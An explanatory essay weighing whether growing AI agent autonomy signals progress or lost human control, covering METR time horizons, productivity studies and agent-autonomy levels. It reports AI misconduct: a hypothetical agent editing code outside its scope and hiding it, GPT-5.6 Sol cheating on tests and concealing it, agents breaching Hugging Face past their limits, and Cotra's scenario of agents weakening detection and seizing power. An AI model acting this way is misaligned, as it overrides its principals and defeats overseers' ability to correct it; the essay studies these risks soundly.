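# Growing AI autonomy: a sign of progress or a warning of lost human control

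## What autonomy and control mean

In artificial intelligence, autonomy loosely means how far a system acts without people directing it. The term has become more important with the arrival of AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, using websites or sending messages. During 2026, agents carried out longer tasks without help, and several acted outside the limits their developers had set. Some people see this growing independence as the measure of progress in the field. Others see it as a warning that people are losing control of the systems they build. Still others think it shows neither until they know the evidence behind the claim.

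These people often mean different things by the same words. "Autonomy" can mean at least three things, and "loss of control" can mean anything from a stray edit to a file to the end of human authority over a machine.

### What an AI agent is

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, defines an agent in its Preliminary Report as a computer system that can "plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals" using the tools it has. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions.

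An agent is built around a model, the trained program that produces text or other output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes how developers give the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and write the code, called scaffolding, that joins these together. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model then repeatedly plans, takes a step with a tool and uses the result to plan again, with much less help from people than a conversation would need.

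An agent can mistakenly delete a file or send an email, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually has no effect outside the chat until somebody acts on it. The same model can run in a chat window or in an agent with access to a company's payroll, so one can't judge how autonomous it is without knowing which tools and permissions it has.

### Three things people call autonomy

Suppose a software firm has two repositories, each storing a project's code and the history of its changes. One holds the website and the other the billing system. The firm runs a coding agent. A customer reports that the checkout page shows the wrong total, and somebody passes the report to the agent.

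Autonomous capability is how long or difficult a task a system can complete without human help, such as finding a fault, writing a repair and testing it. Researchers often express this capability as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The finding applies only to those kinds of task. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours still fails at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

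The firm has told the agent that it may edit the website repository without asking anyone. This is granted autonomy, the freedom that people or product settings give a system to act without approval. The website repository is the agent's authorised scope for the task. If the firm had required a person to approve every change, the agent would have had less granted autonomy but would have been just as good at finding faults. Feng and colleagues grade this sort of autonomy by five roles that a user can play. Regulators have begun to look at it too. Hindustan Times reports that the Reserve Bank of India, in draft guidance of June 2026, proposed that the firms it regulates classify their models by criteria including how much autonomy they have and which actions they can take.

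Then the agent traces part of the fault to a tax calculation in the billing repository and changes that as well, although nobody had assigned it that repository. This is an unauthorised action, meaning one outside the authorised scope, whatever the cause. An engineer might have left an access setting too wide, an instruction might have been ambiguous, or training might have rewarded finished work more than respect for limits. Even if the change is correct, it is still unauthorised, because scope depends on what people permitted, not on what the software allows.

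Autonomy also has an older meaning, a person's capacity for self-rule, which is the ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. Bengio and colleagues use the word this way when they discuss risks to human autonomy. Nothing in the checkout story requires the agent to have this capacity, but headlines about agents "going rogue" imply that agents have it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the phrase for this reason, arguing that it humanises agents and hides several separate issues behind one dramatic one.

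### How the three come apart

The three need not rise and fall together, as the firm can see by changing one thing at a time.

Suppose the firm changes only the agent's model, replacing it with a stronger one. The agent can now repair faults it couldn't repair before, but it works in the same repository with the same permissions. Or suppose the firm keeps the old model and switches off the approval step for releases, so that the agent's repairs go straight to customers. The agent is no more capable, but it does more alone because a manager changed a setting. Finally, suppose the model and settings stay the same, but the agent edits the billing code without permission. An observer could say of all three cases that "the company's AI has become more autonomous", although the first is a gain in capability, the second a change of settings, and the third a breach.

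A weak system can commit a breach as easily as a strong one, for example by confusing two folders. The number of unauthorised actions also depends on what people have authorised. If the firm adds the billing repository to the agent's scope on Monday, an edit that would have been a breach the previous Friday is now ordinary work. A falling count may therefore mean that agents have become better behaved or only that people have become more permissive, and the count alone doesn't show which.

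*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws a similar distinction in more general terms. It separates factors intrinsic to a system, its capabilities and propensities (what it tends to do), from extrinsic ones such as the deployment context (its intended use and the environment in which it runs). A firm that buys its model from a developer has little control over the intrinsic factors, but it can decide which repositories the agent may access.

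In practice, the three are related. People tend to grant more freedom to agents that do good work, and a more capable agent can do more once it leaves its scope. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, quotes co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who names three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that departs from what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Permissions are part of the environment, but the misaligned goal is a separate condition that neither a long time horizon nor broad permissions create.

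### Control, and two ways to lose it

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to "adjust or halt its behavior" when it acts in unwanted ways (quoted in Overman and Bayati, 2025, *The Oversight Game*). This report uses that definition. Human oversight means monitoring, checking, interrupting or overriding what a system does. Loss of control means that a system operates outside human direction.

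The same edition distinguished active from passive loss of control. Loss is active when the system subverts control. For example, the coding agent might hide its billing change from the engineers who review its work, so they cannot find and correct it. Loss is passive when control lapses without subversion, and Overman and Bayati repeat two causes of this from the report. People may come to trust the agent too much, as when the engineers approve a repair unread after two hundred good ones. Or the agent's decisions may become too many or too complex for anyone to check, as when it makes three hundred changes a day and the firm has three engineers.

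Passive loss is easy to miss because it can happen without any forbidden action. All three hundred of those changes may lie inside the website repository. A firm can also suffer an unauthorised action and keep control throughout, as it does if an engineer notices the billing edit within the hour, undoes it and closes off the access. An unauthorised action is therefore evidence about control, sometimes strong evidence, but is not itself a loss of control.

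Overman and Bayati built a small mathematical model that bears on whether granting an agent more autonomy means less control. It gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot leave the human worse off. At every step, the agent either acts alone or defers, and the human either trusts it or oversees. Only when the agent defers and the human oversees can the human's side replace the agent's proposed action or shut the system down. In the other three combinations, the action goes ahead. The long-run value each player expects is the sum of a shared quantity and a private remainder that the player's own choices cannot affect. If the agent gains by acting alone, then the shared quantity must have risen, and it counts equally in the human's total. The human's private remainder could still fall, since it depends on what the agent does, so the result also requires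 an assumption about the burden of deferring that rules this out.

This result shows that freedom for the agent and safety for the person can go together under certain conditions. Overman and Bayati treat those conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, so the result doesn't show that real agents meet them. They also deliberately give the human no way to override an agent that chooses to act alone, so a person could watch everything the agent does and still be unable to change any of it. By the definition above, that is weak oversight and hardly control at all, unless the agent reliably defers when it should. Much of the dispute is about whether real agents do.

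### The UN panel's threshold

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the panel's press release, the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct ...".

The word "reliably" is important here. The brief responds to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. People eventually stopped those agents, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that stopping them in this one case gives no assurance that people can reliably keep agents under control.

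The word "or" causes more trouble because it can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, people have lost control only when they can neither direct the system, nor constrain it, nor stop it. On a looser reading, they have lost control if they reliably fail at any one of these. Suppose the coding agent strays into the billing repository week after week, and an engineer halts it every time. The firm can stop the agent but can't constrain it, so it still has control on the strict reading but has lost it on the looser one. Anyone who cites the threshold ought to say which reading they mean.

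Outside the panel, the term is used even more loosely. Hindustan Times describes loss-of-control incidents as actions or results in which a system acts outside its intended rules, goals or human oversight and becomes difficult to stop, steer or reverse. It cites a count by the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 11.3 such incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. These are clearly smaller events than the UN panel's definition covers, since humanity is not crossing the panel's threshold about eleven times a day. They may be well worth counting, but a reader who applies the panel's definition to the centre's figure will be badly misled.

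The same shift in meaning affects accounts of a single event. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the newspaper quotes, says of the Hugging Face episode that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the episode a warning of one possible route to loss of control. It does not call it an instance, or estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might come. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 op-ed in Eurasia Review, distinguishes such claims by treating an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention and a system that no one can bring back under control as different levels of failure. The billing edit belongs at the second level. It would have reached the third if an engineer had ordered the agent to stop and the edits had continued,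 whether or not the agent meant to defy anyone.

### The three positions

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects that agents may bring large economic and scientific benefits because they work fast and with little oversight. In the same summary, the panel finds that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. The parties to the dispute interpret these findings differently.

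Some people see growing autonomy as progress. They hold that an agent is better if it can complete more useful work alone, and that its unauthorised actions are faults for engineers to repair. Others see a warning, because they believe capability and permissions are growing faster than the means of control, and that the failures of 2026 are early signs of ones that will be harder to stop. A third group holds that no one can judge whether greater autonomy means progress or danger until someone shows, with evidence, which kind of autonomy has changed.

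## The case that growing autonomy is progress

People who see growing autonomy as progress argue that an agent is more useful when it needs less help. Firms use agents to save people work, and an agent that needs help at every step saves much less of it. In the case of the coding agent, suppose a typical repair takes an engineer an hour, and checking the agent's version takes her ten minutes. If she checks every repair, she can deliver at most six times as many as before, even if the agent becomes ten times faster. Only less checking, or quicker checking, would raise that limit.

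The case that growing autonomy is progress depends on two claims, that agents can now finish much longer tasks alone and that people gain a lot by letting them. The evidence for longer tasks is considerably stronger than the evidence for large gains.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies try to outdo one another on METR's chart of time horizons, and Wall Street investors study it for signs that the boom is tapering off.

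Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR describes the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. It uses well over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. (The geometric mean multiplies n times together and takes the nth root, so one very slow person distorts it less than an ordinary average.) Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task.

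Agents generally fail more often as tasks get longer. METR describes that decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two is the same step as going from one hour to two, which suits a set of tasks that range from seconds to many hours. One way to write the curve is

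p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon, because p equals 1/2 when t equals h. Suppose an agent has an h of two hours and a b of 1. It should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only half an hour, and a firm that wants dependable work should care more about the half hour than about the two hours.

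METR warns against several misreadings of time horizons. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run unattended. Agents typically finish those tasks several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, since they could be divided among many workers. The human times used for comparison are for someone new to the work, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knows the code would often need much less time. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

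### From four minutes to the edge of the chart

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's series up to February 2026 in round numbers. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
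| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to chart) | at least 16 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, doubling roughly every five months. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series and 89 days since 2024. The horizon would grow less than fourfold in a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one.

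Those January figures predate 3 March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, the part of curve-fitting that discourages extreme curves. According to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. That is small compared with a 180-fold rise and with the ordinary uncertainty in the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

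The uncertainty is widest for the best models because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent solves nearly every task, curves with very different crossing points fit its results about equally well. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The entry for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release using five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research.

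On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier.

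Some critics think METR's time-horizon measurements are misconceived. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other agents and very few penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of somebody's job. They are much weaker objections to the claim that later models outperform earlier ones, since the earlier models were measured with the same tasks and human timings. The progress view depends only on that weaker claim at this stage.

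### What longer tasks have delivered

A longer horizon is valuable if people can use it. A striking example from 2026 is the rewriting of Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig and worried constantly about crashes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his reasons for initially deciding against a rewrite in another language. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and rewriting it would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. He couldn't justify a year without improvements for users, so he planned to enforce a stricter coding style instead.

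Sumner then had agents do the rewrite. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of it. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviewed the account on his weblog the day it appeared, 8 July, notes that Sumner had been promising it since 9 May, significantly longer than the rewrite itself had taken. The rewrite must therefore have taken well under two months. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since 17 June and starts 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise barely anyone noticed, which is a very good result for a rewrite. Willison found convincing signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

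The example is a success, with some qualifications. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so the same company made the model, owned the project and shipped the result. A port also suits agents unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one must do. Sumner stopped approving each step, but he replaced that approval with other checks, including trial runs and adversarial review, in which the reviewer's job is to find faults. This is a more modest proposal than removing checks altogether.

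In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied ordinary programming among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones and compared their commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, around the time of adoption. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents, which work alongside a person, and 180% with autonomous agents. The biggest jump came with interactive agents. If all these figures share one baseline, the move from interactive to autonomous agents took commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the old level, a further gain of about 17%.

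Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that software releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that production is a chain and people are its weak links. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. That is low. A toy calculation shows how low. Let M be machine effort and P human effort, start both at 1, and give them equal weight. With that elasticity, output is

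(½M⁻³ + ½P⁻³)^(−1/3)

If M rises to 2.8 while P stays at 1, output rises by about 24%. Even an infinite M would raise output by only 26%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate". Its title names human review as the bottleneck, the same limit that the engineer's ten-minute checks imposed. Supporters of more autonomy can argue that if review is holding output back, letting agents work with less of it should increase output.

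But review is only one human step in that chain. Someone also has to decide what is worth building, and customers have to want it. Apps in a marketplace have already passed their developers' review, so slow review can't explain why total usage stayed flat. The productivity data support the claim that human effort limits output, but they don't show that the missing output would appear if people stopped checking.

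### Work inside the AI companies

AI companies are a favourable place to look for gains from autonomy because they have the newest models and staff who know how to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* tracks how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

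These are real tasks, which answers part of Witkin's complaint, and the success rates roughly doubled in seven months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a gloomier conclusion from the same company's data. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extrapolate METR's chart from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that the task length agents could handle at this success rate at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

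Both descriptions can be right, but Naam's matters more to the question of autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks may save a lot of labour. But its user doesn't know in advance which tasks it will get right, so she has to check them all, and that caps her output again. A rise from 23% to 46% makes each check more likely to find good work, but she still has to check every task.

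Other evidence from the companies also suggests that AI contributes more by assisting people than by working independently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

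Agents achieved little when METR left them to work alone on an open problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The best two models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Human labour on the same project costs roughly $2,500 for each one-percent gain.

### The cost of holding back

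Those who favour autonomy also argue that restrictions prevent useful work, and this argument doesn't depend on agents being reliable yet. Incident reports don't record the work that never happens because nobody let an agent try it. If Sumner had kept to his original plan, no one would have listed the missing rewrite as a failure, but he and his users would still have had the crashes. A firm that counts accidents but not lost benefits will always find that less autonomy is better.

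OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are large numbers, even though the trade was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells such agents. But they measure the value of agents as researchers use them now, with people still central to the work. OpenAI didn't ask how much more the researchers would give up to drop the supervision.

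If a firm waits a month for more tests, it loses benefits worth B but lowers the chance of an accident from p to q. If the accident would cost H, waiting is worthwhile only when (p − q)H is greater than B. For example, suppose the coding agent is worth £20,000 a month and testing would cut the chance of a bad release from 3% to 1%. If a bad release would cost £500,000, the tests save £10,000 on average, so the firm should go ahead without them. If it would cost £5 million, they save £100,000 and the firm should wait. Supporters of autonomy are right to count the benefits lost by waiting. Their case is strong where engineers can quickly undo the damage, as with most faults in a website, but weak where the harm would be huge or permanent, since the benefits of autonomy are usually only delayed.

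They add that waiting may not teach the firm much. Limited deployment, in which an agent does real work for a few users or inside one company, reveals things that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI learnt from watching its agents at work, not from METR's tidy tasks, how poorly they write certain kinds of code. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) credits the company's extensive monitoring of internal deployments with bringing relevant incidents to light. That is a good argument for monitored, reversible deployment, since a firm learns little from an agent whose work nobody inspects. Even sympathetic observers don't expect test scores to settle the matter. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that campaigns for faster growth, welcomed Claude Mythos Preview's result as a new autonomy record but doubted that it would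 by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the hardest test of the progress view because it shows how much the main measure of progress depends on what counts as success. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

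METR usually marks such runs as failures, which gives Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the same runs count as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates to nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that constrain the upper part of the curve, and gave an estimate of 71 hours with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

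The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. A reader could conclude from the same behaviour either that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 or that it was far ahead of every earlier model.

This is a problem for equating progress with needing less help, because a model that finds its own way to a passing score has needed none. If the firm's coding agent made the checkout test pass without correcting the total, the customer would still see the wrong price, and the engineer would be worse off than if the agent had asked her a question. If the model used a strategy that the task disallowed, it also took an unauthorised action, as defined earlier. The same run can therefore count as evidence both of progress and of a reason for alarm.

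Supporters can reply that all this is a flaw in the measurement, and they are right that capability has still grown. Even 11.3 hours is about 170 times GPT-4's four minutes, and five hours, the bottom of the interval, is 75 times. Marking every cheating run as a failure may understate what Sol can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, rather than its own disputed estimate, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That still places Sol far ahead of the models of 2023.

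Even with this reply, it doesn't follow that a model that needs less help is more useful. A horizon can lengthen because a model does better work or because it finds more ways to get around the task, and users benefit only from better work. So growing autonomy is progress only if the agent also completes the task people set, by means they allowed. METR's testing of Sol focused on capability rather than on whether the model meets that condition, and the conduct METR did notice, including the concealment of misbehaviour, was not encouraging.

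## The case that growing autonomy is a warning sign

An agent that goes wrong can do only as much damage as its tools and permissions allow. Those who see growing autonomy as a warning sign therefore worry about how much people have handed over to agents and whether anyone could take it back, as well as how often agents fail.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risks to people rise with the control a user cedes. All four worked at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They rank agents by how much of their own operation the agents control, and list the benefits and risks that come with more autonomy.

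### Five levels of agent

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which set path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist |
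| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

The firm with the faulty checkout page could use a system at any of these levels except the lowest. A router would send the customer's complaint to the website team or the billing team. A system that calls tools would look up the order. A multi-step agent would run one approved function after another until the total was right. A fully autonomous agent would write a new program to correct the total.

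The scale ranks systems by who decides what happens next, not by capability, so it comes close to measuring granted autonomy. For example, a weak model that writes and runs its own scripts ranks above a much stronger one that picks from ten approved functions.

Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy, the top level of their scale, in two ways. In their table, an agent is fully autonomous if its model creates and runs new code, which ordinary coding agents do all day. But they also define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that can write any code but can access only a website's repository meets the first definition and not the second. The first would have them oppose products that programmers already depend on, while the second limits their objection to agents that can get outside the limits people set. The second fits their conclusion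 better, because they favour "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control, but it leaves unclear whether they oppose most of the coding agents now in use.

### Fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about AI agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them under 14 values. They judge that risk grows with autonomy for nine of these values, including accuracy, privacy, safety, security and trust. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they judge that benefits may grow as well.

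Autonomy has real benefits. An agent might help a blind person navigate a busy staircase, and a robot might defuse a bomb so that no person has to. But an agent that can use its owner's bank account to shop can also empty the account.

Autonomy multiplies some of the risks that start in the underlying model. Suppose each step of a task goes right 98% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes. A ten-step task then comes out right about 82% of the time, and a fifty-step task only about 36%. An agent that notices and repairs its own errors would do better. But people can make things worse by trusting a system that is usually right, because they are then less likely to catch its mistakes.

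Security is the paper's best reason for drawing the line below the highest level of autonomy. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block the agent from communicating with outsiders. At the highest level, an agent writes and runs its own code, so it can create breaches its developers didn't foresee.

### From rising risk to a ban

Rising risk alone doesn't justify a ban. Heart surgery is riskier than stitching a cut, but hospitals should offer both. The case for a ban depends on whether moving to the highest level of autonomy adds more risk than benefit.

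Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a multi-step agent brings benefits worth 10 and risks worth 3, for a net benefit of 7. Suppose also that a fully autonomous agent brings benefits worth 14 but carries more risk. If its risks are worth 6, its net benefit is 8 and it is the better choice. If its risks are worth 9, its net benefit is only 5, and developers should stop at the multi-step agent.

Mitchell and colleagues say they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. If the step to full autonomy adds no benefit, any extra risk is enough reason to reject it. But in their appendix, they list complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs in sustainability as benefits of fully autonomous agents. These benefits may be speculative, but so are many of the risks.

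A qualitative review also can't settle which is larger, because it sorts claims under headings without measuring them. Counting nine values against five doesn't settle it either, especially as the headings overlap. If somebody hijacks an agent and uses it to leak a customer's file, that one event counts against privacy, safety, security and trust.

The study of GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues gives this case some support, since the move from interactive to autonomous agents added comparatively little benefit. If benefits level off while risks keep rising, developers should stop before the highest level of autonomy. However, the agents in that study still worked within limits, so it is weak evidence about agents without any.

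Mitchell and colleagues deal with their opponents' arguments rather quickly. Some opponents hope that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, would help to solve problems such as climate change and hunger. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. This restates their position without showing that people could keep control and still get the same benefits.

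### Harm that nobody can undo

One argument against growing autonomy is that a machine acting on an error could cause harm that people can't undo. In 1980, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. If a machine had been free to launch a response, it could have done so before anyone found the mistake.

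On this view, wrongly building a fully autonomous agent is a worse mistake than wrongly banning one, because a government can lift a ban the next year, but the agent may cause permanent harm. Under the earlier rule for deciding whether to wait, even a small chance of harm can outweigh a large benefit if the harm includes losing everything people would otherwise have enjoyed afterwards.

But delay can also do irreversible harm to people who needed the benefit sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. Irreversibility therefore favours a ban only where the harm it might prevent is much larger than the harm from delay.

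The other part of the reply is that nobody can list in advance what an open-ended agent might do. Even a multi-step agent limited to 20 approved functions has about ten trillion possible sequences for a ten-step task, too many for the developer to test. But she can still rule out some actions. If no function or combination of functions can send an email, the agent can't send one. An agent that writes its own code might write the missing function, so she loses that guarantee. She also loses any sound way to estimate the chance of an accident, and the rule about waiting requires that estimate.

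She can recover some of the guarantee by limiting the machine instead of the program, for example by running the agent on a computer that can't reach a mail server. This works only if the limits hold, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got past theirs. The argument is therefore strong against agents that nobody can confine, but for an agent that writes code inside well-enforced limits, its strength depends on the evidence that those limits fail.

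### Russell's question

Stuart Russell raised a more general problem in November 2026 when he asked how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. His concern doesn't depend on any incident or forecast. Developers who mean to build such systems ought to be able to explain why people would stay in charge, and the lack of a failure so far doesn't explain it.

An agent is powerful only when its capability comes with access to things that matter, such as money or computers. A chess program beats its owner every time but has no power over her, because she can close it. For now, people decide how much access to give agents. Russell's question becomes much harder once people can't withdraw that access, which could happen because the agent resists or because people have come to depend on it. Ajeya Cotra and Amodei worry mainly about resistance.

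### Cotra's warning shot

Cotra was one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who examined the Hugging Face attack. Writing in a personal capacity, she called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one people will get. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

Cotra's scenario starts with a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company outside the company's control. The agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw newer, more capable models into the group. As staff handed over more work, the agents would come to control the company and the development of later AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those systems, and the agents could seize power. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the rogue deployment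 within six months, but she did not predict a takeover in that time.

Her evidence about the attack is good, because she and her colleagues studied records of what the agents did over about a week in July, but the rest is extrapolation. Nobody has a way to measure progress toward a takeover, so "more than halfway" is an informed impression. She also believes that the agents could easily have done more to fool human investigators. She may be right, but the records can't establish this because the agents made little effort to do so.

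Each step on the route also depends on the ones before it. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of all five is about 8%. At 90% per step, it is 59%. Small disagreements about each step become a large disagreement about the outcome. But even 8% would be far too high a risk to accept, so critics of Cotra's route need to show that at least one step is very unlikely.

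### Amodei's forecast

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing the pace at which companies improve AI. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that in 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

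METR's October assessment of Anthropic provides some independent evidence of the speed-up. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that none of them can yet design and develop its own successor unaided.

Amodei's forecast has less evidence behind it. He starts from one incident and imagines agents that are just as misaligned but more capable. He presents this as a worry and gives no probability. The forecast also assumes that safeguards won't improve enough in the meantime, which depends partly on companies like his. It does name a period, March to September 2027, and by the end of it people should know much more about what such agents can do.

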